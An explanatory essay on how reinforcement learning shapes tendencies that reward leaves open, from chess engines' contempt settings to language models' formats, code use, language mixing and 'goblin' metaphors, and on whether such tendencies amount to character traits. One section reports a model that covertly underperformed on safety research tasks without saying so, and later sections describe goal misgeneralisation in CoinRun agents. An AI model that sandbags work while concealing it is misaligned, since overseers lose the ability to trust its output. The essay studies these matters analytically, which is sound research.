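A program that plays at odds may readily accept draws because it overrates its opponent, rather than because it likes draws. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of 31 games played that November, in which Leela Chess Zero gave rook odds and the humans had a slow time limit. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. Kaufman explains in the report that Leela's play assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, it evaluates a draw as a good result and often allows one early. Weaker players accept the draw, although Leela would probably have beaten them had the game gone on.

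Contempt can therefore work in two ways. It can change the value of a draw, which is d in W + d · D, or it can change the assumptions about the opponent, which changes W and D. Costalba's penalty and Leela's draw score work in the first way, and WDL contempt and search-contempt work in the second. Nicolet's bonus for keeping pieces on the board also belongs with the second in spirit, though it was only a number added to the evaluation.

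The second kind is what *Learning to Play* calls opponent modelling. Standard search for two-player games assumes that the opponent has the same knowledge as the program. If the opponent plays differently, a model of how it plays lets the program exploit the opponent's weaknesses. Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Against somebody who throws each hand equally often, all three throws have the same expected result, so a player can choose any of them. If the opponent throws rock half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. But a player who always throws paper becomes easy to exploit in turn. Leela takes the same kind of risk when it retreats a knight to a worse square just to avoid an exchange.

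In Joshi's self-play experiment, changing only the assumed strength of the opponent greatly changed the style of play. Two copies of the same network played 100 games at each setting, and a draw was always worth half a win. With ordinary search, about 95% of the games were drawn, and both sides were quick to exchange pieces. When the assumed limit on the opponent's search was reduced to a single position, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. At low limits, the games were full of long-term sacrifices, trapped pieces and middlegame checkmates. This style came from treating an equal opponent as a weak one, which also made both copies play worse.

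It may be impossible to tell a program's values from its beliefs by its moves alone. Suppose one program counts a draw as 0.4 and predicts results correctly. It scores each position at W + 0.4 · D, where W and D are the probabilities of a win and a draw. A second program counts a draw as 0.5 but wrongly believes that a fifth of those draws will end as losses. It scores each position at W + 0.5 × 0.8 × D, which is also W + 0.4 · D. The two programs therefore make the same choice in every position, and an observer could not tell them apart from any number of moves.

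A program that assumes a fifth of its draws will turn into wins in effect values a draw at 0.6, so it favors quiet positions. Underrating an opponent therefore leads to sharp play only if the program also assumes that the opponent will make most of its mistakes in sharp positions. WDL contempt is based on roughly that assumption, but Sadler warns that it doesn't hold for every pair of players.

Comparing a program's predictions with its results is a better way to separate the two than changing its opponent. Of the two imaginary programs, the second would predict many more losses than it suffered. Leela's WDL estimates allow this comparison. Changing the opponent works only if the program revises its beliefs, so that a belief about weak opponents disappears against strong ones. The odds networks don't revise theirs, and keep predicting human mistakes from anyone they play.

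### Set by people or learned in training

People set contempt deliberately, unlike the opening preferences in McGrath and colleagues' four AlphaZero runs. Vizvezdenec raised Stockfish's default from 21 to 24 and wrote down why, whereas no one decided that run 1 should answer the Ruy Lopez with 3...a6 and run 2 with the Berlin. A user can also change contempt between games, and the same network will immediately play differently. Changing run 1's preference would require retraining it or altering its priors. Anyone can confirm contempt's effect on play by setting it to zero, while the explanation of the AlphaZero preferences is still partly conjecture.

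Stockfish with contempt set to 24 avoided exchanges consistently across openings, and would have met any behavioural test for a stylistic disposition. Someone who had only the game records would have had no reason to suspect that this came from a line in a settings file.

People who set contempt don't control its results in detail. Sadler chose a rating gap of 400 points but was astonished by 5.g4, and the reader whose Leela preferred ordinary moves had entered the same gap. The setting generally biased Leela towards complications, and what the network had learned about chess determined which complications it rated as promising.

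The odds networks fall in between. People chose the training conditions, a human-like opponent and a missing piece, and training then adjusted millions of parameters to suit them. No setting removes what these networks learned, so anyone who wants different play has to change the search or load another network. Their treatment of draws also seems to depend on the handicap used in training. When Leela's rook-odds program received a network trained for rook odds instead of one trained for knight odds, Kaufman (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, expected it to be "far less willing to give up draws". Presumably, a network trained with only a knight missing evaluates positions with a rook missing as so bad that a draw is a good result, while one trained without the rook evaluates them more favorably. Both networks learned how to treat draws from conditions that people chose, without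 anyone specifying that treatment directly.

### Do any programs lean towards draws untaught?

A real leaning toward or away from draws would have to appear in an ordinary network, with contempt at zero, when two moves have the same expected score but different chances of a draw. The experiments with AlphaZero and Leela don't isolate such a case. AlphaZero drew most of its games against Stockfish, but two strong, well-matched programs would do so whatever their attitude to risk. The same explanation applies to the exchanges in Joshi's ordinary self-play games.

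When a draw counts as half a win, the search uses only the expected score, so the quiet position and the sharp one from the first example get the same value. A preference for either would have to come from the priors or from errors in the value estimates.

A program whose training happens to make it favour the Berlin may draw more games than one that favours 3...a6, even if it has no general preference for draws. Sandmann and colleagues found a bias towards safe moves in Leela's policy, which is the closest these programs come to caution they weren't taught, but that bias was an error rather than a way of choosing between equally good moves.

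Estimation errors could push a program the other way. Sharp positions are harder to judge, so their estimates probably contain larger errors. A program may then pick the positions it overrates and appear to favor risk, as the Q-learning agent did. Averaging over many simulations should reduce this effect in Leela but may not remove it.

To test whether networks lean toward or away from draws, researchers could collect pairs of moves to which Leela gives equal expected scores but very different chances of a draw. They could play out many games from each move to check that the scores are equal, then compare networks trained with different seeds, first without search and then with a long search. If some networks consistently chose the drawish move and others the sharp one, and a long search did not change this, training would have given each network its own tendency to choose safer or riskier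 moves.

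## What reinforcement learning preserves and amplifies in language models

AlphaZero starts from random parameters, so any preferences it has must have formed during training. A language model already has habits when reinforcement learning begins, because its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text written by people. This pretraining gives the model a probability for every way of continuing a text, including many ways of explaining, joking and setting out a calculation.

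Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks each final result, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct solution to an equation earns 1 whether the model reasons in English, Chinese or Python, and whether it is terse or chatty. The reward favors one way of working over another only when that way produces more correct answers.

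A popular training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the answers within a group by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets -1.73. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in an answer gets the same number, so a joke in a correct answer gets as much credit as the algebra. If jokes are equally common in right and wrong answers, the credit and blame cancel out on average, but they may not in any one group.

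### How equal rewards can widen a gap

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question in style A 60% of the time, in style B 30% and in style C 10%. Styles A and B always lead to the right answer and C never does, so the expected reward, J, is 0.9.

The model doesn't store these probabilities directly. It computes a number z for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

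p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one logit raises that option's probability and lowers all the others. The effect of a logit on the expected reward is therefore

∂J/∂z_i = p_i · r_i - p_i · Σ_j p_j · r_j = p_i (r_i - J)

| Style | Probability | Reward | p(r - J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | -0.09 |

Training changes each logit in proportion to the last column. A and B earn the same reward, but A's logit rises twice as fast because the model uses A twice as often and so gets credit for it twice as often. After one step of size 1, A has 61.4%, B 29.8% and C 8.8%, which means B's share has fallen even though B never produced a wrong answer.

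If training continues in small steps, the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to 1 at the start to about 4 to 1 when C has fallen to 1%, and to about 10 to 1 when C has fallen to 0.1%. The process slows as C disappears, because J approaches 1 and there is less to correct. Without C, every answer would have earned a reward of 1 and the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1. The gap between the two kinds of right answer therefore grows only while the model is still learning to avoid wrong ones.

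AlphaZero's search, by contrast, preserves an existing preference between equally valued moves but does not by itself strengthen it. Real language models are more complicated than the example because their logits depend on billions of shared parameters, so changing a model's behaviour on one question changes it on others. The example shows that equal rewards can widen a gap, but they may not always do so.

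### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers sometimes subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π · ln(π / π₀)

It is 0 if the two policies are identical. In the example, every policy that avoids C earns the full reward, but some of these policies are much further from the start than others:

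| Policy | Reward | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A 67%, B 33% | 1 | 0.105 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 1 | 0.149 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.511 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.204 |

With a penalty of weight β, training maximises J - β · KL(π‖π₀). At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one option to another must bring no gain, so r - β ln(π/π₀) has to be the same for every option. Solving for π gives

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

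The probabilities of options with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so A and B stay at 2 to 1. If β is 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, for A and B and 1 for C. After normalization, the probabilities are 65.7% for A, 32.8% for B and 1.5% for C. As β approaches 0, C's probability approaches 0 and those of A and B approach 67% and 33%.

The penalised objective therefore gives no reason to favour A more than the starting model did. If a trained model uses A ten times as often as B, the cause must be the path training took or a difference in reward that the example leaves out. Many experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues, set β to 0. All four policies in the table are then equally good, and the objective no longer pulls the model back to a ratio of 2 to 1.

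### Staying close to the start

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than other kinds of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

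One study trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated skills. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task. Models that improved by a similar amount through supervised fine-tuning lost earlier abilities, most of all in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model would forget, whichever training method they used. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small test problem. In that problem, a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all earn the reward, so the reward clearly leaves the choice among them open. Reinforcement learning found a solution fairly close to what the network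 already did, while supervised fine-tuning learned whichever solution its arbitrary labels specified.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest optimal policy. This seems to conflict with the example of the three styles, where the nearest optimal policy has A and B at 2 to 1 and training goes past that ratio. The results differ because the proof treats each update as keeping the rewarded answers and fitting the policy to them, which would only remove C, while a plain step on the logits also raises A relative to B.

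Actual training also seems to fall a little short of the ideal. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest perfect solution to the digit problem and trained a network to copy it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

A ratio of 4 to 1 is still a small departure from the starting model. Supervised training on answers in style B alone would move the model much further, to a KL of 1.204. Reinforcement learning can thus keep a model close to where it started and still exaggerate its habits. By the same reasoning, a habit unrelated to the task should often survive training. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills rather than habits, and they note that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

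### One format out of several

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can rarely tell where a model's habits came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The training text included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

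- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as Python code.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, also in code but laid out differently.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with school-level word problems, rewarding only the right answer. A small model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy improved most. But by the end, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly, as one would expect if its answers had become less varied.

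In most runs the winning format was also the most accurate one, so the reward favoured it as a means to correct answers. But in three cases, the winner was not the format that was most common at the start, not the most accurate, or neither. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet switched to TinyGSM. Another had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 and began with similar shares, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and it ended up less accurate than the first model. A third model, with 1 billion parameters, ended up answering mostly in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate.

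The gradient p(r - J) helps explain how a less accurate format can win. Suppose the format with a 62% share is right 20% of the time, the format with a 28% share is right 21% of the time, and the remaining answers are always wrong. J is then about 0.183. The logit of the common format rises by 0.62 × 0.017, or 0.011, and that of the better format by 0.28 × 0.027, or 0.008, so the common format pulls further ahead although it is slightly less accurate. These accuracies are invented, and the formula can't explain which format won in the larger model from that model's starting shares. Zhao and colleagues think that a larger model may be better able to answer correctly in ordinary language, so that format may have become the more accurate one during training.

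The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With β at 0.001, the small model stopped using its other formats. With β at 0.01, it still preferred TinyGSM but kept some answers in ordinary language, and it was about as accurate. If training could change only the mix of formats, each format's share at the optimum would be proportional to its starting share times exp(accuracy/β). Two equally accurate formats would then keep their starting ratio even under a weak penalty, but an advantage of one percentage point in accuracy would multiply that ratio by 2.7 when β is 0.01 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.001.

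The clearest and most trivial example of an open choice in the paper is between single and double quotation marks. Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on TinyGSM, whose solutions begin with a short note inside quotation marks. Python treats the two kinds identically there. The model used a mixture at first, then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy improved at the same time, but the quotation marks can hardly have been the reason. A run with another seed might settle on the other kind, much as separate AlphaZero runs settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

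The training method also affects how much a model's habits narrow. PPO, which the researchers used for most of their runs, and the related method GRPO generally led to a single format. Expert iteration produced only a mild shift. It collects the model's correct answers, removes duplicates and trains the original model on what remains. This is close to removing style C and leaving A and B as they were. Zhao and colleagues similarly suspect that the shift is mild because training returns to the original model each time.

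### Rewarding answers at random

If a coin toss decides the reward, every answer has the same expected reward, so the reward favors none of them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models this way and found that one family of models still changed consistently and got better at mathematics.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. It started with 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and they trained it with GRPO using five different rewards:

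| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same treatment usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues looked for something the Qwen model did that the others didn't, and found that it often wrote Python code while solving a problem. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained code, and after training with random rewards the figure was as high as 95.6%.

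Writing code was useful to this model, but not to every model with the same habit. To test the effect directly, the researchers made each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python:

| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct without code | Change when made to use code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
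| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | -19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | -2.8 points |

Rewarding correct answers therefore favours using code to solve problems in the two mathematical models and discourages it in the other two. This training led Qwen2.5-7B to use less code. It led Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use more at first, then gradually less as its reasoning in words improved.

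*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. On one set, rewarding correct answers reduced the paper's measure of code use from 89.1 to 12.4, but it was 94.2 after training with random rewards. On another set, random rewards lowered the measure from 57.3 to 48.2, so random rewards don't strengthen every common habit.

### Why noise might favour a habit

Random rewards in GRPO on balance favour tokens that were already very likely, even though they are as likely to push an answer up as down and the pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safety limit in the method. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, usually a fifth, further pushes in that direction no longer count. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 100%, so its upward pushes always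 count, while its downward pushes stop counting once it has fallen to 72%.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased the model's accuracy or its use of code, though these runs were erratic and some improved by luck. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to later work. They revised the paper in February 2026, and its summary now gives clipping as the explanation.

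Chen and colleagues had disputed this explanation two months earlier. In their repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the updates than the ordinary random pushes did. They agree that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they don't accept that this explains the better scores. Their runs are stronger evidence than the comparison of sizes, because a small bias that always points the same way can outweigh larger pushes that cancel out.

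Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because random rewards damage them less, but their formula doesn't explain a gain. In a group of 16 answers with 12 correct, an accurate reward gives the correct answers a combined advantage of 3. With random rewards, the expected loss of advantage is also 3, so the expected advantage is zero. The formula may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but something else must improve their answers.

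The original result is in some doubt. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

### Remembered test questions

The Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, its figures fell to 0% and 2%.

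Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They also found that Qwen's MATH-500 score before training was much higher without the usual chat formatting, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

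*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of a Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. During this training, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by changing the activity of particular neurons in those layers. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of having memorised the problems, but the Llama and OLMo models didn't.

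Chen and colleagues replied that contamination can't fully explain the gains. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a strong Llama model trained on another model's answers, while a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the problems gained little. But they report that both the original Llama model and the model that supplied the answers show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their results suggest that having seen a test isn't enough for a gain, but they don't show that a model can gain without having seen it.

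This dispute is mainly about accuracy. Memorisation could explain why the Qwen model got more answers right, but its use of code also rose from 65% to 95.6%, and that change in method happened whether or not the model had learned any mathematics. Memorisation and code use may be connected, since Shao and colleagues noticed that the model stopped using code when they retold a familiar problem as a different story. Random rewards may have strengthened a way of responding to familiar problems that includes the code and the remembered answer. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine check, which would also be useful for studying habits. If a habit grows as much under random rewards as under real ones, its growth is not evidence that the real reward favoured it.

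### Mixed languages

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported an unplanned habit in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but not for using one language throughout. The model's reasoning became hard to read, partly because it mixed languages.

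For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the desired language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance in the company's tests.

If the choice of language had made no difference to the original reward, a perfect training process could have removed the mixing without any loss in performance. The small loss suggests that mixing sometimes helped the model earn reward, for instance because a term or a way of working was more familiar to it in one language than in the other. But the loss could also come from training itself, since a model trained on two rewards may learn each of them less well. Either way, the choice made little difference to the original reward, and DeepSeek settled it by making language part of the reward, much as animators did with natural movement.

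### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may not be an example of a taste that no reward produced, even though hardly anyone would set out to reward them. OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

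OpenAI had trained the models to adopt this personality, using a reward for playing it well. The company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. In the Nerdy setting, the reward therefore in effect favored mentions of goblins, although nobody had intended it to.

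OpenAI's comparison doesn't exclude the possibility that the reward favoured playfulness rather than goblins themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so training may have reinforced the mentions along with the playfulness, just as it can reinforce a joke that appears in a correct answer. OpenAI could test this by replacing the word "goblin" with something duller in a set of answers, leaving the rest unchanged and scoring them again.

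The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting, the only one where OpenAI applied the reward. As mentions increased in Nerdy responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other responses. Raising the word's logit by the same amount in both settings would produce this pattern. Suppose the word appears in 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, and training raises its logit by 0.69 everywhere, which doubles its odds. The shares then roughly double, to about 18% and 0.2%.

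Later training probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which a model's own answers become examples for more training. Besides goblins, the company found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

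The reward favoured goblins in one setting, and the habit spread to settings where that reward didn't apply. OpenAI doesn't report how its other rewards scored creature words in ordinary conversation. They may have been neutral, and they evidently didn't penalise the words enough to remove them. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5 and the rewards for ordinary answers might have concluded that no reward had produced the habit. To rule out reward as the source of such a habit, an investigator has to check every reward the model has received, as well as those of any earlier model whose answers it learned from.

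OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. For Codex, its programming tool, the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This suppresses the habit without removing it, and users can switch the instruction off. The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward, but the company doesn't report doing this.

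### A tendency without a known cause

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The tendency grew during reinforcement learning. Unlike in the goblin case, OpenAI could not point to a particular reward, and it did not find the exact cause.

When a tendency grows during reinforcement learning, the timing alone does not show that the reward encouraged it, or that the model developed it independently of any reward. A behaviour can grow because it earns more reward, but style A became more common and B less common even though both earned exactly the same reward. The Qwen model wrote more code under rewards that had nothing to do with code, and the goblins spread from a setting that rewarded them to others that may not have.

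Investigators could try to separate these explanations by scoring matched pairs of answers, with and without the behaviour, under every reward used in training. If the scores differed, they could train the model again without the reward responsible. If the scores were equal under every reward, they could repeat the training with other seeds and from other starting models. A tendency that appeared with every seed but only from one starting model would probably come from pretraining, while one that appeared with only some seeds would be due more to chance.

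## From playing style to character traits: the argument and its objections

A model that does worse work on some tasks without saying so can seem sly, and one that keeps bringing up goblins can seem whimsical. Both descriptions go beyond what was observed. Someone who calls a colleague sly expects them to be sly in other matters too, to stay that way next year, and to do it even when honesty would be easier.

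### What a trait adds to a style

A stylistic disposition is a consistent way of settling open choices, but a character trait must show up in a wider range of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes a definition of "global" traits by the philosopher John Doris, who doubts that most people have them. A global trait must be stable, meaning that it appears repeatedly in the same kind of situation. It must also be consistent across different kinds of situation, including those that make it hard to act on. For example, a temperate person is moderate at restaurants week after week, but also at home, with both food and drink, and whether alone or in company.

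Many philosophers require more than consistent behavior. On the traditional view outlined in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, virtues and vices are also "rationally informed". An honest person, for example, tells the truth because other people rely on it. A man who blurts out whatever he thinks may tell the truth just as often, throughout his life and in any company, but most people would call him tactless rather than honest. Cheerfulness and shyness seem to be traits even in people who have no reasons for them, so the requirement suits moral traits best.

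These definitions do not refer to reward. Developers can train a trait into a model by rewarding it, so a trait need not be a stylistic disposition. It is less clear whether a trait can also arise without any reward that favours it, as AlphaZero's reply to the Ruy Lopez did.

### Whether people have broad traits

Human beings may not meet the definition either. Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, argued that behaviour depends heavily on small changes in circumstances and concluded that, to put it crudely, "people typically lack character". He and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, relied on experiments like these:

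- Of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth, 88% helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 4% of those who had found nothing.
- When a woman in the next room seemed to have hurt herself, 70% of people who were alone tried to help. Only 7% did so when they sat with a stranger who ignored the noise.
- In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give an innocent person what they believed were lethal electric shocks.

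Doris accepts that a few people may be truly compassionate, but he thinks most people have only local traits, each of which holds in one narrow kind of situation.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the dime experiment had replication problems. In 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, though on average fewer than four of the about 16 people present did.

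The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) replies to Doris more directly. It traces part of the scepticism to a 1928 study of children, which found a correlation of only about 0.20 between honesty in one situation and honesty in another. More recently, Meindl and colleagues had students report on their own behaviour for nine days. Honesty, compassion and fairness at one moment correlated at 0.35 to 0.74 with the same quality later that day, and averages over one half of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 with averages over the other half. Self-reports may exaggerate people's consistency, but a study that used recordings of speech also found sizeable correlations. The chapter concludes that radical scepticism about moral traits "is not well supported".

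Averaging explains much of the apparent conflict. If single acts have a correlation of r, a standard formula predicts the correlation between two averages of n acts each:

R = n · r / (1 + (n - 1) · r)

If r is 0.20 and n is 20, R is 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. A trait can therefore predict someone's overall behavior well even if it poorly predicts what they will do on a single occasion.

In tests of AI systems, one striking answer is weak evidence of a trait, and so are a thousand answers to the same kind of question. Even behavior that is very steady on average across ordinary conversations might change under pressure. Milgram's participants were presumably kind enough on most days, but many of them gave what they believed were painful shocks when an experimenter told them to.

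### The argument

The case for unrewarded character traits in AI systems runs as follows:

1. Game-playing agents acquire stable, distinctive tendencies that their reward does not fix.
2. The conditions that produce these tendencies also hold for language models. Many solutions earn the same reward, and training reinforces whatever it has already produced.
3. Tendencies of this kind, if they are broad enough, are character traits.

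The conclusion is that some traits of AI systems arise without anyone rewarding them.

The argument is incomplete because it establishes only what would follow if such tendencies were broad enough, not that any of them are. Someone could accept all three premises and still believe that equal rewards only ever produce trivial habits.

### The tendencies that reward does not explain

Much of the apparent personality of game-playing programs has another explanation. AlphaZero seems to sacrifice material for active pieces mostly because it judges positions well, and Leela's aimless play in endings looks like indifference. Stockfish avoided draws because its developers programmed it to.

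Lin goes too far in the other direction by treating playing style as a "projection of the internal architecture of beliefs, values, and intentions". AlphaGo regularly won by half a point, but this probably came from indifference to the margin rather than a preference for narrow wins.

Some tendencies remain after these exclusions. Separate AlphaZero runs prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and Hanabi agents adopt private codes. The premise needs only a few such cases, so it is true, but these cases are the least like character. The tendencies that spectators describe in human terms, such as daring or patience, are the ones best explained by reward or a developer's decision.

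This may be because, in chess, reward is more likely to influence a broad tendency than a narrow one. Suppose a bias lowers a chess program's expected reward by 0.001 each time it decides a move. If it affects all 40 moves of a game, the loss is 0.04, or two percentage points of expected score, and training has a good chance of correcting it. If it affects only one move in a hundred games, the average loss is 0.00001 per game, and training is very unlikely to remove it.

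Language models may be different, because a program that checks only whether a sum is right does not score warmth or humour. A model could therefore be warm or cold in every answer without losing reward. However, developers also train models on judgements of whole answers, and those judgements can favour a manner of speaking, as they did with goblins.

### When a harmless tie stops being harmless

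An arbitrary preference can matter a great deal if circumstances change. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so fetching the coin and running to the right earned exactly the same reward.

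When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them for a goal other than getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end to find out what it was running towards. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time. Its value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change that estimate. The agent had learned a policy of going right and a value estimate that rated the wall highly, and neither depended on the coin.

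*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment and reported that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly more often than a program that jumped and ran to the right at random, which got the coin in 55.50%. The difference may have come from the agent avoiding monsters and lava.

AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez varied from seed to seed, but Langosco and colleagues saw the same misplaced goal in CoinRun with several seeds. Running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to fetch a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Even when reward leaves a choice open, the outcome can be predictable if the network or the training method favours one option.

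At first the problem looked easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

Later results are less comforting. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going there nearly always earned the reward. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about the same in a second maze, with keys and chests, and about 1% in a third.

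Rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the mouse to pursue the cheese. Suppose the best possible return in each level is 1, and a mouse that ignores the cheese gets only 0.2 when the cheese isn't in the corner. If 1% of training levels have the cheese elsewhere, ignoring it lowers the average return by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. This is a near tie by most standards, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. If the cheese is elsewhere in every level after training, the same policy loses an average of 0.8.

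Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A level in which the mouse ignores the cheese has high regret, so the method chooses such levels more often. When the best possible return was known exactly, their most flexible version worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. With estimated returns, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests maze.

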